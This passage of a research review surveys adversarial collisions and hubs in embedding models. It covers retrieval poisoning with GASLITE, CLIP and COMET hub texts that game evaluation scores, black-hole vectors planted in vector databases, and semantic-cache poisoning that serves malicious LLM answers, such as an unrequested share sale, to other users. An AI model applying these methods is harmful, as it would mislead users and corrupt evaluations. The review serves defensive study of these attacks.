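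These general passages also worked on queries from other collections, especially those with a narrow subject, such as finance questions or scientific claims. Ben-Tov and Sharif suggest that a varied sample of queries covers narrower subjects well. An attacker could therefore target searches on such a subject without having any of its queries.

### Vector length and crowded embeddings

The nine models differed greatly in how vulnerable they were to the attack. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that models tended to be more vulnerable if they used the dot product as the score or if their embeddings were crowded into a narrow range of directions.

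With the dot product, a hub can outscore the correct answer just by having a longer vector. Suppose the hub from the earlier example, which had a cosine of 0.24 with each query, is compared with a correct answer that has a cosine of 0.6. If all the vectors have length 1, the hub scores 0.24 and the correct answer scores 0.6. If the hub's vector is three times as long, it scores 0.72 and ranks above the correct answer, even though its direction hasn't changed. The extra length raises the hub's score for every query at less than a right angle to it, so the attacker no longer has to find a direction close to all of them.

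GASLITE's passages had unusually long vectors on these models, and the attack was more successful where the vectors were longer. Contriever, the most vulnerable model, uses the dot product, but the models that use it were not all equally vulnerable. The attack found very long vectors on Contriever but not on a version of MPNet trained for dot products, and Ben-Tov and Sharif leave open why.

The crowding of directions is called anisotropy. One measure is the average cosine of random pairs, which would be close to 0 if a model spread its embeddings evenly. For pairs of single tokens, Chen and colleagues measured averages of 0.20 for MiniLM and 0.74 for E5, and all 40 models they tested were anisotropic to some degree. Ben-Tov and Sharif compared random passages and also found E5 more anisotropic than MiniLM. Among the models that use cosine, they found that a single passage for a topic tended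 to succeed more often on the more anisotropic ones.

The formula for the centroid doesn't fully explain this. Anisotropy raises the hub's score, but it also raises the scores of all the honest texts that the hub has to beat. A simple model shows why the hub can still gain. Suppose that every embedding is the sum of a part that all texts share and a part of its own at a right angle to it, and that two unrelated texts have cosine $\rho$. If the own parts of a query and a passage have cosine $t$, the whole embeddings have cosine $\rho + (1-\rho)t$. A hub that consists only of the shared part has cosine $\sqrt{\rho}$ with every query. The passage therefore beats the hub only if

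$$t > \frac{\sqrt{\rho} - \rho}{1 - \rho} = \frac{\sqrt{\rho}}{1 + \sqrt{\rho}}.$$

With $\rho = 0.05$, the passage scores higher than a text with no particular content if $t$ is above 0.18. With $\rho = 0.7$, $t$ must be above 0.46, so in the crowded space the passage has to match the query's particular content much more closely to rank first.

Real embeddings are more complicated, and the evidence is only a correlation across a few models that differ in training data, design and purpose. Contriever, for example, wasn't trained on MS MARCO, which might help explain why it was weak even against passages filled with sample queries. Ben-Tov and Sharif leave the question of cause to later research. Training the same model twice on the same data, with and without a penalty for crowding, could give stronger evidence about the cause.

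Anisotropy also matters less when the attacker has only one target. For $k = 1$, the formula gives a cosine of 1 for any $\rho$. This agrees with Ben-Tov and Sharif's single-query results, where GASLITE reached about 0.97 on both MiniLM and E5. Spreading embeddings more evenly might therefore make hubs harder to build but still allow collisions with one known text.

### Natural and adversarial hubs

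Hubs also occur without an attacker. In a collection of embeddings, some items are the nearest neighbours of many others with unrelated meanings. Researchers call this hubness, and it is common when vectors have many dimensions. An attacker can produce a much stronger hub than those that arise by chance.

*Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (Zhang, Suya and colleagues, 2024) compares natural hubs with deliberately made ones in image search. The models embed captions and images in the same space, so a user can type a description and get the images with the closest embeddings. The test used 25,000 captions to search 5,000 images, so an average image would come first for five captions. The strongest natural hub came first for 102. Zhang and colleagues then changed an image's pixels slightly to move its embedding towards the centroid of 100 random captions. The altered image came first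 for more than 21,000 of the 25,000 captions.

Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai (2026), in *One Single Hub Text Breaks CLIP*, looked for a text that CLIP embeds close to many images. CLIP is a family of models that embed texts and images in the same space. Researchers use it to grade computer-written captions with CLIPScore, which is 2.5 times the cosine between the caption and image embeddings, or 0 if the cosine is negative.

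Their search has three steps. It first averages the embeddings of a set of photographs to find the ideal position. A second network, which they trained to turn embeddings back into text, then proposes 4,096 captions for that position, and the program keeps the best. Finally, the program replaces the caption's tokens one at a time, trying every token in the vocabulary for each replacement and keeping several versions of the caption as it goes. The program uses only the embeddings that the model returns. For the standard CLIP model, the last step took about three and a half hours on eight graphics processors.

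The result was a 23-token string that begins "today color photo" and includes fragments such as "dishstaged mms middle". On photographs from the MSCOCO collection, its average CLIPScore was 0.842, compared with 0.759 for captions written by people, and it scored higher than the human caption for 78.6% of the images. The program built a separate string for each of ten models, and every string outscored the human captions for more than half of the MSCOCO images. On nocaps, a collection of photographs unlike those used in the search, only five of the ten did. The string with the highest rate on MSCOCO, 90.0%, outscored the human captions for 41.1% of the nocaps images, so some of its success depended on the kind of photograph.

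The string has some relation to the images, since they are all photographs and most are probably in colour, but those words alone can't justify a higher score than a correct description. The string succeeds partly because correct descriptions score so low. Their average CLIPScore of 0.759 means a cosine of only about 0.30, and the hub needed just 0.34 to beat it. Deguchi and colleagues found that CLIP places texts and images in separate regions. During the search, the string's embedding left the text region and moved towards the middle of the images, where no ordinary caption lies.

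It is harder for a hub text to rank first in a search than to beat a single caption. Deguchi and colleagues added the hub text to a collection of captions and searched it with images. On the standard CLIP model, the share of images with a correct caption in first place fell from 50.5% to 44.2%. Adding a random caption made no difference. The drop is small, even though the hub beats most human captions one at a time, because to rank first it had to beat thousands of captions at once, including other captions of the same image. The drop also doesn't count searches in which the hub replaced a wrong caption. On the model with the 90.0% result, the share fell from 70.4% to 41.1%.

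Hubs can also get falsely high scores from models that compare text only with text. COMET is a neural metric that researchers widely use to compare machine translation systems. In *Hacking Neural Evaluation Metrics with Single Text*, Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai (2026) searched for one string to submit as the translation of every sentence. The string scored 79.1 out of 100 for English to Japanese and 67.8 for English to German. Both scores were higher than those of M2M100, a translation model that translated each sentence separately.

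### Placing vectors at the centre

Many search systems keep their documents' embeddings in a vector database. An attacker who can write to that database doesn't need to craft a text, because they can store any vector with any document. In *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) study a "black-hole attack", in which the attacker computes the centroid of the stored vectors and adds new vectors close to it.

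The attack works because the centre is both empty and close to everything. Let $h$ be the centroid's direction and $\|c\|$ its length. For any stored vector $x_i$ of length 1, the average cosine with all the stored vectors is exactly

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} x_i \cdot x_j = \|c\| \cos(x_i, h).$$

If a vector in the direction $h$ has a positive cosine with $x_i$, it is closer to $x_i$ than the average stored vector is, because $\|c\|$ is less than 1. Li and colleagues measured an advantage of 0.23 to 0.24 on three models.

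To rank first, the new vector must be closer than even the nearest stored vector. In a space with few dimensions, some stored vector usually lies nearby by chance, but distances vary much less in a space with many. If the vectors follow a bell-shaped distribution in many dimensions, the squared distance between two of them is almost always about twice the squared distance from either one to the centre. In simulations by Li and colleagues, the centroid was almost never the nearest neighbour with ten dimensions, but with 1,000 it could be the nearest neighbour of every vector. Adding more vectors weakens the effect because each one could be closer than the centroid.

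Real documents also cluster by subject, and a single centre is too far from most of them. Li and colleagues therefore used k-means to divide the database into more than 3,000 clusters and placed vectors at the centre of each. The added vectors amounted to 1% of the database. When placed at a single centre, they filled about 30% of the top-ten places. The table shows the results for many centres with exact search, given as ranges across three embedding models.

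| Collection | Top-ten places taken | Queries with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 68–77% | 90–94% |
| Natural Questions | 47–58% | 70–80% |
| MS MARCO | 30–55% | 46–72% |

An accidental control confirms that the position matters. When the program calculated each centre from only one stored vector, the "centres" were random documents' embeddings, and vectors placed there took less than 2% of the top-ten places.

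The attack often did better without the stored vectors. Li and colleagues collected queries from public datasets, embedded them with the same model and used the centres of these embeddings instead. On a collection of 138 million documents, the attack's share of top-ten places rose from 64.0% to 81.5%. Queries tend to be short questions or names, and their embeddings often lie in a different region from those of the documents. A vector placed among the query embeddings is therefore closer to a new query than most documents are. This version had little effect where queries and documents had similar embeddings, as in a collection of Quora questions.

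The 1% figure amounts to about 88,000 vectors for MS MARCO, compared with at most 100 passages in Ben-Tov and Sharif's tests. The two attacks also require different access. A person who can only submit documents can't choose their embeddings, because the system computes them from the text. The black-hole attacker has to write to the database itself, or publish a dataset with ready-made embeddings that others load without recomputing them. The document attached to a false vector can be ordinary text that the similarity model would never have placed there. Its score is then not the model's error, because the model didn't compute the vector from that text.

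## Collisions against models the attacker cannot inspect

Calculating gradients requires a model's parameters, which companies often keep private. An attacker can instead build a collision on a substitute model, which is similar but has public parameters, and then submit the collision to the private model. A collision that also succeeds on the private model is said to transfer.

Suppose an attacker uses a substitute $g_s$ to build a text $c$ for the target text $x$. The text transfers to another model $g_t$ with threshold $\tau_t$ if

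$$S_{g_t}(x, c) \ge \tau_t.$$

In a ranking, $c$ must rank high enough instead. The transfer rate is the share of texts that pass this test. Since the search uses only $g_s$, a high rate may mean either that the models make similar errors on the same strings or that the texts have something in common with their targets that most models would detect. In the second case, the texts aren't strictly semantic collisions.

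### Early tests

In 2020, Song and colleagues tested on two tasks whether collisions built on one model transfer to another. For the Microsoft paraphrase data, they built collisions on one BERT model and tried them on a second BERT model and RoBERTa. The two BERT models started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the random seed for their final training. For dialogue, they tested transfer in both directions between the bi-encoder and a poly-encoder, which keeps a separate vector for each token of the conversation and weights these vectors when it scores a reply. These two models also shared a pretrained network. The table shows how many collisions succeeded on models other than the one they were built on.

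| Method | BERT to other BERT | BERT to RoBERTa | Bi-encoder to poly-encoder | Poly-encoder to bi-encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 64.5% | 0.0% | 77.4% | 71.3% |
| Natural | 41.4% | 0.0% | 71.4% | 68.2% |
| Regularised | 38.9% | 0.0% | 60.5% | 56.0% |
| Token substitution | 34.0% | 0.0% | 55.3% | 48.9% |

When collisions are transferred between related models, the four methods always rank in the same order as they do by average score on the original model. A collision that scores well above the threshold is probably more likely to still work on a slightly different model.

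The failure on RoBERTa is harder to explain. RoBERTa has a different vocabulary from BERT, so it splits a string of word fragments into different tokens, which could explain why collisions made of fragments failed. But the natural collisions also failed, and they consist mostly of ordinary words. Song and colleagues tested no other pair of pretrained networks.

Transfer was also weak in search. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas built sets of 10 and 50 passages on each of seven search models and tested them on the others. An attack succeeded on a question from Natural Questions if any passage reached the top 20 results. When built and tested on Contriever, 50 passages succeeded for 99.2% of the questions. Most success rates on the other models were 0.0% and the rest were minimal, even though the seven included both Contriever and a version of it trained further on MS MARCO.

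Li and colleagues suspect that the search relies too heavily on one model's gradients and that the models' stored token vectors differ too much, but they tested neither idea. Vector length may also matter, since all seven models use the dot product and a string that produces a long vector in one model may not do so in the others. In another of their tests, adversarial passages built on Contriever had vectors about 8.5 long, compared with 1.7 for ordinary passages.

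Ben-Tov and Sharif also tried GASLITE's passages on models other than the one they were built for. The passages transferred less well when they targeted a wide range of queries. *Someone Hid It* (2026), which attacks search models built from large language models, describes transfer between such models as hard because they have so many parameters.

### Collisions in a semantic cache

A semantic cache saves the cost of running a language model by reusing its earlier answers, including across users, as Wu, Wang and colleagues explain in *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems* (2026). It handles each question in three steps:

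1. It embeds the question and finds the stored question with the closest embedding.
2. If their cosine reaches the threshold, it returns the stored answer without running the language model.
3. Otherwise, the language model answers, and the cache stores the new question with its embedding and answer.

An attacker can exploit the third step by submitting a text that draws a harmful answer from the language model and whose embedding is close to that of a question another user is likely to ask. The cache stores the text and the answer. When someone later asks that question, the cache returns the harmful answer.

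Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested this attack with 50 ordinary questions from Natural Questions and a collection of 4,185 malicious instructions. For each question, their program searched for a suffix that would bring an instruction's embedding close to the question's. The search replaced tokens in the suffix for up to 1,000 steps and penalized high perplexity. It used BGE-small as the substitute model, while the test cache used E5-small with a threshold of 0.8.

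The attack has two versions. One tests each candidate text on the cache, which is slow because earlier entries have to expire between tests. The other tests candidates on the substitute first and sends only promising ones to the cache. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines candidate texts, serves as a comparison. The table shows how often the benign question matched the attacker's entry, including on two commercial services.

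| Method | Test cache | AWS Bedrock | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 36.2% | 12.4% | 15.2% |
| Candidates checked on the cache | 86.9% | 80.6% | 88.3% |
| Candidates checked on the substitute first | 83.1% | 78.2% | 86.7% |

A match doesn't always cause harm, because the language model sometimes refuses the malicious instruction when the attacker first submits it. On the test cache, users would have received a malicious answer for 81.1% of the questions with the first version and 77.1% with the second. In a demonstration with a financial assistant, a user who asked about market news got a stored response that placed an order to sell 5,000 shares. Match rates stayed between 81.0% and 84.6% with different language models behind the cache, because the cache compares embeddings before the language model runs.

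The commercial results are the most direct evidence that these collisions work on systems an attacker can't inspect. But Zhang and colleagues don't name the services' embedding models, so it is unclear how closely the substitute resembled them. The sample also has only 50 questions, so a rate of 83% is uncertain by about 10 points in either direction, and the differences between the two versions mean little.

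These rates also measure something different from Song and colleagues' transfer rates. If a candidate fails on the cache, the program continues searching and tries another. If each candidate had an independent chance $p$ of transferring, at least one of $n$ candidates would succeed with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.2$, eight candidates would give a success rate of 83%. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many candidates each question needed, so their results show that the whole attack often succeeds, but not how often a single collision transfers.

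They also report no matches in a "clean" condition, but don't say whether the cache contained the malicious instructions without their suffixes. Testing the instructions alone would be a useful control, because E5 models often give unrelated texts high scores. The genetic algorithm's 36.2% suggests that they would have matched about a third of the questions at most.

### Transfer between embedding models

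In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues built collisions on each of four small embedding models and tried them on all four. Each row shows the model behind the cache, and each column shows the model used to search for collisions.

| Tested on | Built on MiniLM | Built on GTE | Built on E5 | Built on BGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 93.4% | 80.1% | 55.9% | 50.7% |
| GTE | 78.6% | 92.1% | 60.4% | 56.1% |
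| E5 | 54.2% | 58.3% | 94.0% | 86.9% |
| BGE | 49.8% | 52.6% | 81.7% | 93.1% |

Collisions transfer well within two pairs of models, MiniLM with GTE and E5 with BGE, but only about half to three-fifths transfer from one pair to the other. The main test used BGE to attack E5, the most favourable of the 12 combinations of different models. Using BGE as the substitute against a MiniLM cache would have given a rate of about 51%.

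The way the attack code computed embeddings may have affected these figures. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, notes that for all four models the code used the vector of the marker that begins the text. Only BGE was designed for this, while the other three average their token vectors. In a test of a different attack, switching MiniLM to averaging lowered the share of texts that passed the threshold from 67.3% to 54.3%, but switching made little difference for E5 and GTE. The table's rates for MiniLM may therefore be too high.

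In an independent test, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026, *LaCache*) built 200 texts using BGE-large and tried them on four other models. They set each model's threshold so that all 500 pairs of genuine paraphrases still matched. Each text contained the victim's question in full, so it was related to its target and should have transferred more easily than a true collision. The table compares the results with those of Zhang and colleagues, who used BGE-small.

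| Tested on | Zhang and colleagues, threshold 0.8 | Liang and colleagues | Liang and colleagues' threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| E5 | 86.9% | 38.5% | 0.888 |
| GTE | 56.1% | 59.5% | 0.904 |
| MiniLM | 50.7% | 23.0% | 0.617 |
| Qwen3-Embedding | not tested | 65.0% | 0.556 |

All the genuine paraphrases scored at least 0.888 on E5, so a threshold of 0.8 was lenient for this model. However, Zhang and colleagues describe the threshold as conservative because the software they used defaults to 0.7.

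A higher threshold could explain the lower rate on E5, but not the lower rate on MiniLM, where the threshold was more lenient. Texts built on BGE also transferred better to E5 than to GTE in one study, but better to GTE in the other. The pairs in the first table may therefore depend on the test conditions.

### Why the results differ so much

The low score needed to match a cache entry probably explains part of the gap between caches and search. Liang and colleagues repeated the cache attack with full access to the embedding model and got 80% of the texts past BGE-large's threshold of 0.80. Of those that passed, 62% scored below 0.85 and nearly all below 0.90, while 95% of genuine paraphrases scored at least 0.857. Most of these collisions would therefore rank below a genuine paraphrase. They would probably also fail in a cache that already contained a genuine paraphrase, since the cache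 picks the closest entry.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues found a similarly narrow margin on E5. Raising the threshold just enough to reject 5% of genuine matches cut the attack's success from 91.6% to 4.1%. The search wasn't designed to reach the higher threshold, so an attacker who knew about it might do better. But a low threshold alone doesn't make transfer easy, since none of Song and colleagues' collisions scored above the 0.5 they needed on RoBERTa.

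The number of targets may also matter. Li and colleagues needed passages that ranked high for many questions, whereas each cache collision had to match only one. Ben-Tov and Sharif found weaker transfer for broad targets, which is consistent with this explanation, but no study has varied only the number of targets.

The evidence is mixed on whether shared training helps collisions transfer between models. Zhang and colleagues report better transfer between models with similar architectures and training objectives, though they don't measure that similarity separately. Song and colleagues' collisions transferred only between models from the same pretrained network, which supports the idea. But Li and colleagues found almost no transfer between the two versions of Contriever, so a shared origin isn't enough. It may not be necessary either, since the highest rate in Liang and colleagues' test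 was on Qwen3-Embedding, which comes from a different kind of language model than BGE. None of these studies includes EmbeddingGemma 2 and Gemini Embedding 2, which would make a useful test because Google trained the first to match the second's embeddings.

The type of model might also matter. Song and colleagues failed to transfer collisions between cross-encoders, which read both texts together, so a collision might depend on how particular tokens in the two texts interact. In a bi-encoder, the collision's embedding only has to be close to the target's. This conjecture can't explain the failures in Li and colleagues' study, because all seven of their search models are bi-encoders.

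Adding a suffix to an instruction instead of writing the whole text probably doesn't explain the high rates, because the attacker controls fewer tokens, which should make a collision harder to build. The perplexity penalty probably doesn't explain them either, since Song and colleagues' natural collisions transferred less often than their unconstrained ones.

A more likely explanation is that the suffixes contain words from the target question. Song and colleagues barred such words, but Zhang and colleagues didn't. In an example from *Similarity Is Not Validity*, the question is when the bridge spanning the Hoover Dam was built, and the colliding text contains "bridge" and "hoover dam". The whole text scores 0.950 on E5, and the part with those words scores 0.969 on its own. Any competent embedding model is likely to respond to these words, so the text could transfer even if the models share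 no unusual errors.

A result from search also fits this explanation. *Tricking Retrievers with Influential Tokens* (2025) used an embedding model called GTR-base to build its passages. These transferred very well to search engines that match words instead of embeddings, mainly because they contained important words from the queries. The explanation remains untested for the cache attack. A direct test would be to repeat that attack with Song and colleagues' word filter. If the transfer rates fell sharply, most of the original matches would have come from the target's own words.

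## Why collisions exist and what they show about similarity scores

Attacks have produced collisions on cross-encoders and bi-encoders, and on models built from BERT and from much larger language models. There are four plausible explanations. Collisions could be unavoidable in any system that keeps similar texts together. Models may also have learned to ignore differences that matter, may behave unpredictably on text unlike their training data, or may rely too heavily on shared words and topics. More than one of these can be true, and which ones are true affects which defences can work. For example, training could not remove collisions if they were unavoidable.

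### Embeddings as fuzzy hashes

The argument that semantic collisions are unavoidable comes from a comparison with cryptography. A cryptographic hash turns data of any length into a short code of fixed length, such as 256 bits. Programs use these codes to check passwords and detect altered files. There are more possible inputs than codes, so some inputs must share a code, but the hash is secure as long as nobody can find such a pair. Designers therefore aim for the avalanche effect, in which changing one bit of the input flips each bit of the output with 50% probability. An attacker who gets close to the desired code then has no hint about what to change next.

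An embedding model, by contrast, has to give texts with similar meanings similar embeddings. A semantic cache works only if "How do I reset my password?" and "I forgot my password, how do I change it?" get nearly the same embedding. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues describe the embeddings in a cache as fuzzy hashes, which give similar inputs similar codes. They call this property locality and argue that it conflicts with the avalanche effect and that semantic caches are therefore inherently vulnerable to collisions.

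They support the argument with their lower bound on the share of matches that are wrong, $1 - \Pr(\text{stored answer is right})/\Pr(\text{match})$. If a stored answer is right for 1% of incoming questions and the cache returns it for only 0.5%, the bound is $1 - 2 = -1$, which gives no information. The bound is useful only when the cache returns an answer for more questions than the answer fits, and such a cache is already matching too freely.

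The proof also uses only the definition of conditional probability, not locality, so it would hold even for a cache that matched questions at random. For a perfect cache, which returned each answer for exactly the right questions, the bound would be 0. The bound therefore can't show that collisions are unavoidable.

The verbal argument also has a gap. A single model could give *related* texts close embeddings, as locality requires, and still give *unrelated* texts distant ones to resist semantic collisions.

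Cryptographers have even built hashes that preserve a kind of closeness and still resist attack. Fleischhacker, Larsen and Simkin (2021), in *Property-Preserving Hash Functions from Standard Assumptions*, do this for Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two strings of bits differ. Their method uses only the two hashes to tell whether the original strings differ in at least $t$ positions:

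1. It turns each string into a set by computing $2i - x_i$ for the bit $x_i$ at position $i$. The string 101 becomes {1, 4, 5} and 100 becomes {1, 4, 6}. Each position where the strings differ produces two numbers that appear in only one of the sets, here 5 and 6.
2. It stores each set in a small table. In every row, it adds a code for each number to a column that a random function selects. This table is the hash.
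3. To compare two strings, it subtracts one table from the other, which cancels the numbers that the sets share.
4. It looks for a cell with a single remaining code, identifies the number and removes it from the whole table, then repeats. If the table becomes empty, the count of removed numbers gives the distance. If the process gets stuck, the strings are far apart.

The method could give a wrong answer if several codes added up to the code of another number. Such sums may exist, but finding one would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. So even an attacker who knows the whole hash function can't find two strings that it compares wrongly.

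Locality and resistance to attack are thus compatible, at least for Hamming distance. Similarity in meaning is harder because it has no exact definition that a program can compute. Hashing the embeddings wouldn't solve this, since a hash that preserved their distances would also preserve the model's mistakes. The mathematics of such hashes is also incomplete. *Property-Preserving Hashing for $\ell_1$-Distance Predicates* (2025) covers the sum of the absolute differences between two lists of numbers, but leaves Euclidean (straight-line) distance for future research. Euclidean distance gives the same ranking as cosine similarity for embeddings of length 1.

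Locality, meaning that replacing or adding one word moves an embedding only slightly, forces errors when that word completely changes the meaning. A model with this property scores "Which painkillers are safe in pregnancy?" and "Which painkillers are not safe in pregnancy?" as alike. But those questions are related, so locality doesn't explain why unrelated texts collide.

### Counting strings and embeddings

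Another argument that collisions are unavoidable counts how many embeddings can stay clearly apart. A semantic collision needs only a high cosine, and the argument can't rely on two texts having exactly the same embedding. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that transformer language models, the kind behind most current embedding models, give different inputs different internal representations. They also found no exact collisions in billions of tests on six models.

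Embeddings of length 1 lie on the surface of a sphere. All the points whose cosine with a given point is at least 0.9 form a cap around it with an angular radius of 25.8°. In $d$ dimensions, a cap of radius $\theta$ covers this fraction of the sphere, according to a formula in *Truly Optimal Euclidean Spanners* (2019):

$$\frac{1}{2}\, I_{\sin^2\theta}\!\left(\frac{d-1}{2}, \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

Here $I$ is the regularised incomplete beta function, which software can evaluate. The fraction shrinks roughly like $(\sin\theta)^{d-1}$ as the dimension $d$ grows. For 768 dimensions and a cosine of 0.9, it is about $4 \times 10^{-279}$, so covering the sphere takes at least $10^{278}$ caps. The caps must overlap to leave no gaps, which increases the number needed, but a result in *On some covering problems in geometry* (2014) limits the increase to a factor of about 10,000, so about $10^{282}$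 caps are enough.

BERT's vocabulary of 30,522 tokens allows about $10^{448}$ strings of 100 tokens, so the average cap must contain at least $10^{166}$ of them. Each has a cosine of at least 0.9 with the cap's centre, but the cosine between two strings on opposite sides of a cap could be as low as 0.62.

Caps with half the radius would guarantee a cosine of at least 0.9 between any two strings inside, but covering the sphere would take at least $10^{500}$ of them, more than there are strings. A theorem by Kabatiansky and Levenshtein, which appears in *Negative curves of small genus on surfaces* (2011), implies a sharper result: at most about $10^{361}$ points can all have cosines of 0.9 or less with one another. The theorem holds only when the number of dimensions is "sufficiently large", so this figure is an estimate for 768 dimensions.

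Since $10^{448}$ is much larger than $10^{361}$, many strings must have close neighbours. We can group the strings by choosing any one, putting it with every remaining string whose cosine with it exceeds 0.9, and repeating until none are left. No two chosen strings have a cosine above 0.9, so there are at most $10^{361}$ groups, with an average of at least $10^{87}$ strings each.

This still doesn't prove that *unrelated* strings collide. Replacing 16 of a string's 100 tokens gives about $10^{90}$ variants, so near-copies alone could fill a group of that size. The result also depends on the number of dimensions. Gemini Embedding 2 has 3,072, which raises the limit from $10^{361}$ to about $10^{1444}$, and the counting argument no longer shows that any two 100-token strings must collide.

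Even a successful counting argument would show only that collisions exist, as they do for cryptographic hashes. In practice, embedding collisions are easier to find. If embeddings were spread evenly over the sphere, an attacker guessing at random in 768 dimensions would need about $10^{278}$ attempts to reach a cosine of 0.9 with a given target. Ben-Tov and Sharif's GASLITE tests at most $100 \times 20 \times 128 = 256{,}000$ strings, and it reached average cosines of about 0.97 on E5 and MiniLM, although its triggers could include the query's own words.

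Locality explains much of this difference. A text slightly closer to the target scores slightly higher, so the search can improve it step by step. But with a perfect measure of meaning, the same steps would lead to a paraphrase. The search finds unrelated text only because the model's score also rises for changes that don't bring the text closer in meaning, and locality doesn't explain why that happens.

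### Differences that a model has learned to disregard

One possible reason is that training leaves the model insensitive to differences that matter. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues studied this in image classifiers in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018). A classifier is invariant to a change if its output stays the same. Invariance is useful when a cat moves to another part of the picture, but not when the cat is replaced by a dog.

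They built a classifier that could also run backwards. It computes as many numbers from each image as the image contains, but it uses only the first 1,000, one for each class, to classify the image. They combined these 1,000 numbers from one image with the remaining numbers from another and ran the classifier backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second image but got exactly the same class scores as the first.

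The classifier's top guess was wrong for 29.5% of the test photographs, compared with 28.7% and 30.4% for two ordinary networks, so it wasn't unusually weak. A gradient search produced the same kind of failure on a standard network, ResNet-152.

Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the problem largely to cross-entropy, the usual training objective for classifiers. It rewards correct labels, but once a few features are enough to predict them, it does little to make the network use others. In an artificial task that supports this explanation, a network learned to tell whether points lay on a small sphere or a large one. It classified every test point correctly, but the researchers could move a point from the small sphere to the large one without changing the prediction. A second classifier, trained on the numbers in the network that the first classifier didn't use, didn't have this weakness, so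 the missing information was present in the network.

Changing the training may also make the problem worse. Jacobsen, Behrmann, Carlini and colleagues (2019) found in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that image classifiers trained to withstand small changes were more vulnerable than ordinary ones to changes that alter an image's true class but not the prediction.

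Something similar could happen with text. A paraphrase model learns whatever features separate the labelled matches from the non-matches. If separating them never depends on whether a text is a coherent sentence, the model may give incoherence little weight. The embedding could still contain information about coherence. Nikolaou and colleagues showed that language models keep different inputs distinct, and Elaasar and Lopes recovered nearly half of their short health instructions exactly from the embeddings. The problem is therefore more likely to be how much each difference affects the score than a loss of information.

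The same collision can show that a model is both too sensitive and too insensitive, depending on which texts are compared. Suppose a gradient search, which works by finding tokens that change the score a lot, starts with "the the the" and ends with a different nonsense string that scores 0.95 against a question about football. Neither string has anything to do with football, so the large rise means that the model is too sensitive to the change between them. The model is also too insensitive to the difference between the final string and a real paraphrase of the question, because it gives them similar scores even though their meanings are completely different. In their 2018 paper, Jacobsen and colleagues make the same point about images, where the description depends on which original one compares the altered image with.

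This flexibility also weakens the explanation, because saying that a model is too invariant to the difference between two texts nearly restates that they collide. The explanation adds something only if training on particular pairs causes the invariance. The image experiments support that claim for classifiers, but they don't test it for similarity models.

### Text unlike the training data

Gradient searches mostly produce strings unlike anything in the training data, so a model can give them almost any score without increasing its training error. An attacker can then choose the strings that happen to score high.

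If this explanation is right, collisions should become rarer when the search has to produce ordinary text. The fluent collisions from Song and colleagues are mixed evidence for this. On the Microsoft paraphrase data, these collisions succeeded for almost all targets, even though GPT-2 assigned them about the same probability as the real sentences. So a text doesn't have to be improbable to produce a collision.

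In summarisation and document search, however, requiring fluency cut the success rate by more than two-thirds. This fits the prediction, but the fluent search also had far fewer options, which might by itself have reduced the success rate. With 128 shortlisted words for each of 20 positions, it can produce about $10^{42}$ strings, compared with $10^{90}$ for the full vocabulary. A fair control would shortlist 128 random words at each position, giving the search equally few options without requiring fluency.

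Another possible defense of the explanation is that two ordinary sentences can form an unusual pair. The target about Legato's stockholders and its collision about a member of the House of Representatives are both plausible sentences. But a paraphrase dataset made up mainly of pairs on similar topics would contain few such combinations, so the model might never have learned to reject them. If this is right, models trained contrastively on many unrelated but sensible pairs should resist fluent collisions better. Song and colleagues' experiments don't separate this effect from other differences between models.

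Jacobsen and colleagues conclude that the network failed at the artificial task with two spheres because it left useful information unused, not because it had too few training examples. More examples of the same kind may therefore not make a model use that information.

### Shared words and topics

Models also make systematic mistakes on ordinary sentences, which suggests that they rely on shared words and topics as a shortcut. This shortcut often works in natural text because paraphrases usually mention the same things. *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) tested cases where it fails.

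Their program starts with a pair of paraphrases, such as "A tiger is being bitten by a serpent" and "The snake bites the tiger". It converts one sentence into a graph showing who does what to whom, changes the graph by a fixed rule and turns it back into a sentence. Swapping the animals' roles gives "The tiger bites the snake". This altered sentence, called a foil, shares more words with its source than the true paraphrase does. The program keeps a foil only if an entailment model classifies it as contradicting the source with more than 90% confidence. Two people checked 200 of the remaining foils and judged that 98% to 100% had changed the meaning, depending on the dataset and annotator.

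The researchers tested 29 embedding models on about 13,000 examples. The table shows how often a model scored the foil at least as high as the paraphrase.

| Change to the sentence | Foil scored at least as high |
|---|---|
| Replacing a word with its opposite | 30.96% |
| Adding or removing a negation | 29.17% |
| Swapping roles | 20.84% |
| Removing a detail | 10.33% |
| Replacing a word with a more general one | 8.69% |

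The models usually scored the true paraphrase higher, so they don't rely on shared words alone. But the results were much worse when the paraphrase shared fewer words with the original. Some paraphrases came from PAWS, where word overlap averaged 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and others came from a collection written by ChatGPT, where it averaged 0.4. An E5 model's combined accuracy score fell from 0.94 on the first set to 0.69 on the second, and a MiniLM model's fell from 0.92 to 0.56. The two collections differ in other ways, so word overlap may not account for the entire drop.

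The same shortcut could explain many successful attacks. GASLITE's trigger for Harry Potter queries contains "wizard" and "Radcliffe", and a colliding text in the cache attack contains "bridge" and "hoover dam". A model that overweights such words will give the whole text a high score, whatever the rest of it means.

But shared words can't explain every collision, since Song and colleagues' unconstrained search succeeded for nearly all paraphrase targets despite their word filter. Some of the permitted words may have suggested the topic in combination, but "moreover author elk telling assert honest exact inventions" has no obvious connection to a sentence about company shares.

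Resistance to one kind of error also doesn't guarantee resistance to the other. Sentence-t5-large did best in Li and colleagues' test, scoring 0.95 and 0.80 on the two collections. It belongs to the same Sentence-T5 family as the model whose similarity scores move towards a fixed value when the unrelated token "lucrarea" is repeated.

### How two models can disagree about a change

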